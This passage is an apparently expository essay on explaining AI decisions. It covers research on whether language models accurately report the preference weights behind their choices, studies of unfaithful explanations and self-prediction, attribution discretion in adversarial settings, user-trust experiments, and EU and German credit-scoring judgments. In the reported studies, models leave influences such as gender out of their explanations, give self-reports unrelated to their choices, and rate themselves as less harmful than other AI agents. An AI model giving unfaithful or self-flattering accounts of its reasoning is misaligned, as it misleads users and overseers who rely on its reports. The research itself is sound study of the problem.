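| Ordinary preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models served as a control because they had never seen the characters' choices. The fine-tuned models had probably kept some of their common-sense preferences, which a good guesser could have matched. But the original models' reports had almost no relation to the fitted weights, so guessing can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50.

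These correlations are still modest. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights, and one of 0.74 means about 55%. Correlation also misses some errors that matter for trade-offs. If a model added 40 to every weight it reported, the correlation wouldn't change, but weights of 20 and 5 would become 60 and 45, so the trade-off rate between them would fall from 4 to about 1.3. But people don't do much better. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of between people's reported and fitted weights is about 0.80.

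For the ordinary preferences, the models chose on behalf of 100 characters who had not appeared in the fine-tuning. When a model picked a cereal for Jean Valjean, it relied on its own idea of what he would like. The models could again have guessed their weights, because the same common sense could produce both the choice and the report. The improvement after training is harder to explain as guessing, since the training reports contained random weights. Some of the improvement may come from learning to use the scale properly, including its negative half.

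### Good choices with poor reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could inspect. Most were from the 2025 Qwen3 family. For each model, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a network that otherwise stays fixed, and saved copies called checkpoints during training. The training data again consisted only of characters' choices.

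At an early checkpoint of Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the weights fitted to its choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its weights accurately without seeing any examples of reports. A tester who checked only the choices would have found the early checkpoint nearly as good as the later one and might have trusted its reports too.

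Models that learned to choose well did not always report their weights accurately. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest, but their reports did not become accurate, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the 31-billion-parameter model gave accurate reports under some training settings, but under others the correlation between its reports and its choices was 0.3 or below. Its choices were just as good in both cases, so a user can't tell from a model's choices whether its reports are accurate.

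The accuracy of a model's reports may depend on where in the network its preferences are stored. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B. When Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter layer by layer, the later checkpoint's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than the early checkpoint's. They suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which normally reports poorly. Its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers did not have this effect.

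### An internal test for a shared cause

A report can be accurate without arising from the process it describes. A model might learn how Macbeth chooses and separately learn a description of Macbeth that happens to match. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from that process. They looked for grounding by testing whether the same components inside the network produce both the choice and the report.

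They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the later one. All of them chose well, with correlations of at least 0.9. The correlation between a model's reports and its choices was less than 0.3 for those built on the early checkpoint and more than 0.9 for the others.

The researchers then scored the adapter's components with a form of Integrated Gradients. The components take the place of factors, and the reference is the model with the new adapter switched off. The software turns the adapter up in steps and records how much each component contributes to the change in the model's output. Doing this once for choices and once for reports gives two sets of scores, *a* and *b*, and the test measures how similar they are:

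$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

If three components score 4, 3 and 0 for choices and 4, 0 and 3 for reports, the similarity is 16/25 = 0.64. Identical scores would give 1. The models with accurate reports averaged 0.34, and the others averaged 0.08.

Attribution scores only estimate what a component does, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the components that scored highest for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to restore the same share of the effect.

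This test is useful because nobody has to understand the report or know the true weights. But it can't yet be used to certify an individual report, because the two groups' similarities overlapped and a low similarity is only weak evidence that a report is inaccurate. All the accurate models were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints might have contributed to the result. The researchers also compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, whose reports were better for some characters than for others, and found a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and accuracy. The delivery company's customers couldn't run the test, because it requires access to the network's parameters.

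### Naming the main reason for a choice

Outside such experiments, nobody instils the preferences, so the true weights are unknown. Freedman and Toni fitted weights to language models' choices between drugs, policies and software products, and had the models name the most important attribute for each choice. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, all small and well behind today's leading models. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred from the weights only 61.0% of the time. Agreement was highest for policies (69.7%). Across models and domains, it ranged from 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policies to 37% for GPT-5-nano without it on software.

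Freedman and Toni infer the attribute they call the driver by multiplying each fitted coefficient by the difference between the two options on that attribute, then taking the attribute that contributes most to the option the fitted weights predict. This is the linear SHAP formula with the other option as the reference case, so the driver depends on attribution scores and has the same ambiguity. Qwen3-14B's policy weights were 40% for effectiveness and 22% for safety. If the chosen policy is one level better on effectiveness and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 40 and 44, and the driver is safety. An answer of effectiveness would then count as a mismatch, even though effectiveness has the larger weight.

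The fitted weights also predict the wrong option in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, the driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so the model could match it only by naming a reason against its own choice. If the model never did so, the match rate in the remaining cases would be 61.0 / 80.4, or 76%. Further mismatches occur when the top two contributions are close. In an analysis that used the model's actual choice, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases in the quarter where these contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

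But anyone who knows the choice can also guess the driver more often than the one time in four expected from picking among all four attributes at random. They can name an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and there are often only one or two of these. If all combinations of levels are equally likely, picking one of these attributes at random would match the driver 59% of the time for a model that always chose the option with more advantages, and 77% of the time for a model whose choices had nothing to do with the number of advantages. The models fall somewhere in between. On average, then, a reader may learn little from the named attribute beyond what the choice already shows.

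Freedman and Toni also checked which attribute had more influence in 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the inferred driver. Setting the inferred driver to medium for both options changed the choice 60% of the time, compared with 31% for the named attribute. The reconstruction therefore identified the more influential attribute more often, though the named attribute frequently mattered too.

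Asking in another way did not help much. In a fresh conversation, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, and the top-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. When the researchers reordered or repeated the problem, the top attribute stayed the same more consistently with these scores than with direct questions. An auditor who took consistency as a sign of accuracy would have preferred the scores, even though they were not much more accurate.

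### Influences missing from explanations

When a language model explains a decision in words, it can leave out a factor that influenced it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to age, skills and personality, but never to gender.

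To measure such omissions, Matton and colleagues calculate two figures for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. One is the concept's effect on the answers. A second language model rewrites the question so that only this concept changes or disappears, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the answers before (*P*) and after (*P′*):

$$\text{effect} = \sum_y P'(y)\,\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

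If a concept can change in several ways, its effect is the average across those changes. The effect is zero when the answers stay the same. In the nurse example, the 54-year-old's share rises from 26% to 70%, which gives an effect of about 0.42. The other figure is how often the explanations present the concept as an influence, which for gender is 0%. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two figures across concepts, so a model scores well if it mentions influential concepts often and others rarely.

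On 30 questions from a test of social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The margins of error were too wide to rank the models with confidence. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

One of the omissions concerned the models' own safety training. A question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous without it, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for the earlier answers. Matton and colleagues think that the mention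 of wealth triggered the caution that developers train into models. GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always cited the tasks they were doing, which had an effect of 0.03.

A faithfulness score alone doesn't show which influences a model's explanations leave out. GPT-3.5 had the best score on the social bias questions, but its explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of safety training. Most employers would probably consider it worse to leave out social bias.

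Because the method changes one concept at a time, it can miss interactions, as it would with the icy and steep road. How often a model mentions a concept is also only a rough measure of the weight it claims to give it. A language model's edits can also produce impossible cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that the method created medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. The method is therefore better at finding large omissions, such as gender in the nurse example, than at checking whether a reported weight of 70% should have been 60%.

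### Explanations as a guide to later decisions

An incomplete explanation may still help readers predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which were more recent than those in most earlier studies but have since been superseded. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first will answer about a different patient who differs in at most two characteristics. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes:

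$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 percentage points that remained, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gains were largest for diabetes (43% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

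A good explanation of a diagnosis might help no matter which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Models seem to have some advantage in explaining themselves, and it appeared in all five families. But other families' explanations still provided nearly nine tenths of the gain for GPT-5. Much of an explanation's value probably comes from stating a reasonable rule for the case, which many models would follow.

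Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

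In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to say how often they would behave in a certain way across many situations, which is harder. One of the nine tests measures, for each subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They tested 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are much newer than the models in the other studies.

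When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own rates had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the same models saw the same questions but predicted the behavior of "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was similar, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's measured rates, at 0.35. The leading models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at predicting how they themselves differed from the rest.

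The only consistent effect of asking about the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If a similar bias affects reports of weights, a chatbot may overstate how much weight it gives to safety, even if it would describe another system's priorities fairly.

Blandfort and Pawar did not test weights, so their results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models had learned unusual preferences from thousands of examples. Blandfort and Pawar's findings are closer to those of Mayne and colleagues than the titles suggest. In both studies, most of what helps to predict a model's behaviour is available without asking the model about itself. The main difference is that an explanation of a particular decision gives the reader a rule to apply to a similar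 case, while a general question about rates gives the model very little information to base an answer on. Customers of the delivery company can therefore expect more from "I chose this route because the other one crosses an icy bridge" than from "I always put safety first".

### Introspection or a stored description

Even an accurate report that nobody could have guessed may not involve introspection, in which a model examines its own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must depend on internal states in a way that someone who saw only the input couldn't reproduce. It must also come from a representation of those states, just as some computer programs can obtain a description of their own data as well as use the data.

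Singh and colleagues found that two well-known types of experiment fall short as evidence that models have access to their own internal activity. In one, models learn to predict labels that researchers have derived from that activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so the task didn't require such access. In the other, models report whether researchers have tampered with their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these cases too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than tampering specifically.

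Singh and colleagues say the random-weights experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but they point out that the models' reports may come from stored self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might also have taught the model a description of Macbeth's tastes, which it can repeat without examining how it chooses. The internal test by Atkinson and colleagues helps settle this because it checks whether the choice and the report depend on the same components. It wouldn't satisfy the second condition, since two outputs can share a cause without either representing it.

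A correct stored description is enough for someone who only wants to know the trade-off rate, but it can become outdated when the model changes. If the delivery company retrains its chatbot on summer routes and the trade-off rate falls from 4 to 0.8, a report that draws on the weights in use should change too, while a stored description could stay at 4.

### Training models to explain themselves

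Plunkett and colleagues made the most direct attempt to improve self-reports with their second round of fine-tuning, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. They trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated this. They used the random target weights as the correct answers instead of the weights fitted to the models' choices. The fitted weights differed from the targets partly because of the models' common-sense preferences, and the researchers didn't want to reward models for reporting only those differences.

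This kind of training needs correct answers, which are available when a choice depends on a few listed attributes. It would be most useful where nobody can check the report, so its value depends largely on how far the skill transfers. Plunkett and colleagues showed that it transfers to ordinary preferences in choices of the same form, but they didn't test other kinds of decision. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records but improved little on other behaviour. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so they were partly describing their earlier versions.

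Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding models directly for explanations that help others predict their behavior. A model could earn that reward by changing either its explanations or its choices so that the two match. The delivery company's customers might welcome a change in the choices, since a chatbot that states a trade-off rate and then keeps to it tells them what they wanted to know. But the company would have to repeat the break-even test after training, because the rate it measured before might no longer apply.

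## Who chooses the explanation and how people read it

The delivery company supplies its own breakdown and benefits if customers like it. How much this matters depends on who the explanation is for. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the giver and receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict.

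An engineer who uses attribution scores to find a fault in a model is in a cooperative setting, and a company that builds a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it largely is too. If one method gives a confusing result, they can try another, and nobody gains from picking the more flattering result. A bank that has refused a loan does have a reason to pick the more flattering one, because the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory.

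The same scores can serve both purposes. The dispatch system's engineers might use a breakdown to find out why an odd route got such a high total, and the marketing department might later put that breakdown on the website.

### The argument from interest and discretion

Bordt and colleagues argue that software explanations computed after a decision are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Their argument has four premises:

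1. The methods leave open choices that change the explanation.
2. No fact about the model settles which choice is right.
3. The party that supplies the explanation has an interest in what it contains.
4. The recipient can't check it.

If all four are true, a company can pick whichever of several defensible breakdowns suits it, without lying or making an arithmetic mistake, and the customer can't show that the breakdown is wrong.

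There is good evidence that companies have a lot of freedom in how they explain a decision. They choose the method, its settings, the reference cases and the model itself, and changing only the reference cases moved safety's share from 12% to 96% for the same route. To show the effect of the model, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes records. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Counterfactual explanations leave a similar choice, since every applicant in the German credit data had more than 100 of them. These are illustrations on small public data sets, so they don't show how far a typical lender could shift its explanations.

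The claim that no fact settles the choice of explanation holds only when the question is vague. Bordt and colleagues compare explanation to clustering, the task of sorting data into groups, where there is often no sense in asking which of two groupings is more correct. That comparison seems right for the question of how much each factor contributed to a complicated model's output. But whether the bank would have approved the loan with £3,000 more income has a definite answer, and so does how much efficiency the dispatch system loses to gain a point of safety. The choice of reference cases also stops being arbitrary once the customer's question is clear. In an adversarial setting, however, the company usually decides which question its breakdown answers.

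*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the more pessimistic conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for all its individual decisions only if the model is already simple. If so, a company with a complicated model couldn't solve the problem just by stating the question more precisely.

The interests of the two parties don't always conflict. A bank that wants an applicant's business has a reason to say accurately what would get the loan approved. Bordt and colleagues accept that someone who expects to deal with the same people for years has an incentive to explain decisions correctly, because a false explanation would damage trust later. This incentive is weak in one-off decisions, and it depends on someone discovering that the explanation was false. The conflict is probably sharpest when a correct explanation would reveal discrimination. Researchers have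 built models whose attribution scores concealed what the models relied on. This shows that such concealment is possible, but not how often companies do it or how often they merely choose the more convenient of two honest breakdowns.

Recipients can rarely check an explanation, since an applicant normally sees only one decision and one breakdown. Applicants could pool their explanations and look for inconsistencies, but they would first need to find each other. Even finding an error may not help much. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. This argument applies less to SHAP than to LIME, because exact SHAP scores come from the model's own outputs. But if Alice, the refused borrower, proved that the credit amount should rank fourth, not first, the bank's decision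 would still stand.

### Fixed methods and access to the model

One reply is that rules could remove most of this discretion. For example, a regulator could require the delivery company to use SHAP with independent filling and to compare each route with every route from the previous month. The company could then no longer replace 12% with 96% because 96% looked better.

*ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to enforce such a rule while keeping the company's model secret. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment that binds it to one model and one set of explanation settings. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation, so the customer can verify that the company carried out the agreed computation without learning the model's parameters. The check would fail if the company quietly switched to another model or method.

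These measures would largely resolve the complaints about open choices and unverifiable results, but they guarantee only that the computation is correct. A correctly computed 12% would still be a poor answer for a customer who wanted a comparison with that morning's other roads.

The company would also still choose the model, because a rule about explanations can't remove its discretion over how to build the system. Since the road and safety ratings have always matched, the company could build a model on either one and make the same choices. If it wanted the word "safety" on its display, it could use the safety rating. Bordt and colleagues count this as another way to influence explanations, but the display would be accurate in either case, since the two models would use different ratings.

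Bordt and colleagues argue that if an examiner has access to the model, the explanations are useless, because the examiner can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on cases the examiner chooses. If the examiner also gets the source code and training data, there is still no uniquely correct explanation, though an examiner with enough time and staff could run powerful tests.

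Calling attribution scores "useless" is a little too strong, because they can still help an examiner decide what to test first. Bordt and colleagues would probably not object, since they accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms. They mainly want the examiner, not the company, to design and run those tests.

Individuals could also have limited access. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes letting people affected by a decision see the factor values the system used, add information about themselves and run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. They should also learn about predictive multiplicity, the fact that equally good models can reach different decisions about the same person. With ten runs, Alice could find out whether a smaller loan would be approved.

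Bordt and colleagues suggest using readable models instead when nobody will trust the company with any discretion. They expect most of their criticism not to apply to these models, but they know of no research on them in adversarial settings.

### Analysts who review a model's decisions

The harm a badly chosen explanation does also depends on how people respond to it. In the human part of an April 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases with and without explanations. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases concerned maternal health, credit, income and real card payments.

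For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the case details. Except in control cases, they also saw a bar chart of the four factors with the largest Shapley values, along with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The display format stayed the same, and only the version of the Shapley value used changed.

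The results are odds ratios, adjusted for differences between participants and cases. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation. The odds ratios for clarity use the average explanation as the baseline.

| What replaces a missing factor | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
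| Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real cases, without regard to the known factors | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real values, each factor drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Real cases that match the known factors | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with selected outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Confidence rose most with conditional filling, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If participants had felt strongly confident in 30% of reviews without an explanation, that ratio would raise the share to about 40%. Conditional filling is also the version that can give a high score to a factor the model never uses.

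Explanations didn't speed up the reviews either. When they used zero as the replacement value, a typical review took about 16% longer. The model's error was a better predictor of participants' accuracy. They did much worse when its risk score was further from the truth, which suggests that many of them followed the score.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The evidence that explanations raise confidence is stronger than the evidence that they don't improve accuracy. The version with the highest accuracy estimate scored 1.19, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is possible. Five professionals are also too few to show how fraud analysts in general respond.

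The study also tested whether standard quality metrics predict how people judge an explanation. One metric measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the highest-scoring factors are removed, and others measure how stable the scores are or how concentrated they are on a few factors. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer factors, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. The researchers didn't test whether the metrics predict how accurately people decide, so a metric might still identify explanations that improve decisions without increasing confidence.

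### People who lose a case in court

An analyst can look at the data and overrule the model, but the person affected by a decision usually has only the explanation. In a study reported in UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation.

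Cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among participants who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These are large shifts for a few lines of text, but the press release's title exaggerates them. The midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, so on average, people who read an explanation were barely trusting by one measure and still distrustful by the other. They also still leaned towards appealing.

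According to the press release, people's feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. If that is right, people responded largely to someone taking the trouble to explain, and a court could get much of the same effect with a wrong explanation. The experiment couldn't test this because the case was imaginary, so there was no real system for the explanation to describe correctly or incorrectly.

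Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose an explanation reduces appeals from 60 to 45 in every 100 cases, whether or not the court was right. Then 15 of every 100 wrong decisions will stand that another judge would otherwise have reviewed. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base litigants' rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. An explanation that discourages justified appeals would defeat that purpose. What people intend to do in an imagined case may differ from what they do when they face legal fees and a deadline.

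Evidence from actual courts is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) notes that judges in His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service now have access to Microsoft Copilot, and that deployment is moving faster than independent research on how AI affects the people the justice system serves. The Dublin results may not carry over to Copilot, because it is a general-purpose assistant rather than a system that recommends rulings.

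### If an explanation persuades either way

Other experiments separate the effect of getting an explanation from the effect of its content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies of "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. In a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, placebic explanations affected users' trust as much as real ones did. In another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But in one experiment, trust rose only when participants thought the explanation came from a human. Content did affect what people could do afterwards. In chess puzzles, players who got explanations they could act on did significantly better on tests than players who got placebic ones.

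People do sometimes react to unfaithful explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), users trusted a language model's responses less when the researchers had told the model to lie about its reasoning. But the lies may simply have looked odd, and the only evidence that the other explanations were honest was the model's own description. A customer of the dispatch system couldn't spot a false explanation by its oddness, because 12% and 96% are both plausible figures for safety.

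Explanations can also improve decisions when people have a problem to solve. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who couldn't solve a problem did much better with a summary of the model's reasoning, or with arguments for and against its answer, than with the answer alone. Arguments on both sides led to the highest accuracy and the least trust in wrong answers. A breakdown that drops the signs of its scores doesn't give readers both sides, because they can't see which factors counted for the decision and which counted against it.

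If people find explanations convincing whether or not they are faithful, a company can't use satisfied customers as evidence that its breakdown is correct. It might also end up with a misleading display without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose the delivery company tries several versions and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. Customers who care about safety will probably prefer 96% to 12%, so the company will keep the version that shows 96%. Fewer complaints also mean fewer chances to discover that the system treats safety differently than customers believe.

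Customers are likely to read a score such as "safety 70%" as a statement of the company's values. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, write that people see even decision systems with few human features as carrying the intentions, beliefs and values of the institutions that use them. People want to know why an outcome is justified as well as how the system produced it. Someone looking for a justification will take "safety 70%" as a promise about the company's priorities.

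Neither the fraud study nor the court study asked participants what they thought the system weighed. To find out, researchers could show one group of customers the 12% breakdown and another the 96% breakdown of the same route, then ask both groups whether the system would accept a route that is 5 points safer and 15 points less efficient. With a trade-off rate of 4, the correct answer is "yes" either way. If the group that saw 12% answered "no" more often, the percentage would have misled them about the trade-off, even if they found it clear.

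## Attribution as evidence in audits and legal disputes

Judges and auditors ask specific questions and rarely have to decide what an automated system weighs in general. They ask whether a lender used an applicant's age, whether a low credit score led to a refusal, or whether a company gave the explanation the law requires. Attribution scores can be good evidence on one of these questions and no help on another, so their value depends on what the law requires someone to show.

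### A credit check for a €10 phone contract

The leading European judgment on explanations of automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

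Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in her position have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. In 2019 an Austrian court found that she couldn't work out from this how her score had been produced. The information also seemed to be wrong, because it included a score that showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

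Even a true statement about equal weights would have explained little. If a rule adds up three ratings with equal weights, an applicant rated 80, 70 and 60 gets 210 and an applicant rated 40, 30 and 20 gets 90. The weights are the same for both, so they can't explain why the rule accepts one applicant and refuses the other. CK also needed to know her own ratings and the pass mark.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what information the company still had to give CK. According to the expert, the company had to disclose at least her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to supply a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. This resembles recovering coefficients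 from many cases, since a false formula would be hard to reconcile with a year of results.

The CJEU instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining this. The CJEU added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the profile behind the refusal did differ from the result that the company attributed to equal weighting, the company must explain that difference too.

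### Would a breakdown meet the standard?

The judgment doesn't prescribe or exclude any attribution method, so a company could offer a SHAP breakdown as its explanation. Whether this would be enough is doubtful. Take a lender that rates payment record (*P*) and income (*I*) from 0 to 100, computes 0.8 *P* + 0.2 *I*, and requires a total of 60. An applicant with *P* = 55 and *I* = 70 gets 58 and a refusal. If applicants average 60 on payment record and 40 on income, her scores are

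$$\phi_P = 0.8 \times (55 - 60) = -4 \qquad \phi_I = 0.2 \times (70 - 40) = 6$$

Software that ignores the signs of the scores would display "income 60%, payment record 40%", which would hide the fact that her income counted in her favour. The scores add up to +2 because her total is 2 points above the average of 56. They explain why she did slightly better than the average applicant, but she wants to know why the lender refused her.

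The averages also make it hard to say that the scores describe what the lender "actually applied". The lender multiplies two ratings by fixed numbers and checks the total against 60. Only the explanation software uses the average applicant's figures of 60 and 40.

The lender could give her the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested by saying that it would have accepted her with a payment record of 57.5 or an income rating of 80. These figures depend only on the rule, her data and the pass mark. Together they also give the trade-off rate of 4, so she would learn more about the lender's principles from a short table with one change per factor than from a single counterfactual.

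A breakdown could still help with one part of the standard, making clear which data the company used. To do that, it should list every factor, not only the top four, and the software should use independent filling. A plain list of the model's inputs would show the same thing more simply.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule where a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that raises this objection must instead give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Someone other than the company can then check the explanation. The Vienna court had worried that companies could otherwise supply incorrect information without anyone noticing. CK herself may still have to rely on an official who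 has the formula and the time to use it.

### The SCHUFA judgments

A larger dispute in Germany centred on the word "weighting". In 2023, four people asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores, which banks, phone companies and landlords use to judge whether people will pay. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled largely in their favour in October 2025. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, the court ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weighting of its most important criteria.

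On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The right to an explanation in the GDPR applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The CJEU held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision, but only if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily when deciding about a contract. The Dresden court hadn't established that this had happened to the four claimants. SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden.

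The written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other, and that it can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret.

The claimants already had what looked like a breakdown of their scores. SCHUFA groups its data into types, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, use of credit and length of credit history. According to Rijo, SCHUFA's 2023 letters listed the scores it had sent to other companies over the previous twelve months, each with a probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for every data type. The Berliner Zeitung reports that these letters would not be enough if the Dresden court finds that the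 claimants have a right to an explanation.

It's easy to see why ratings without weights are not enough. Suppose a bureau rates a person's risk from 0 to 10, with 2 for payment defaults and 8 for recent credit activity. If it gives payment defaults a coefficient of 0.8 and credit activity 0.2, the combined risk is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$$

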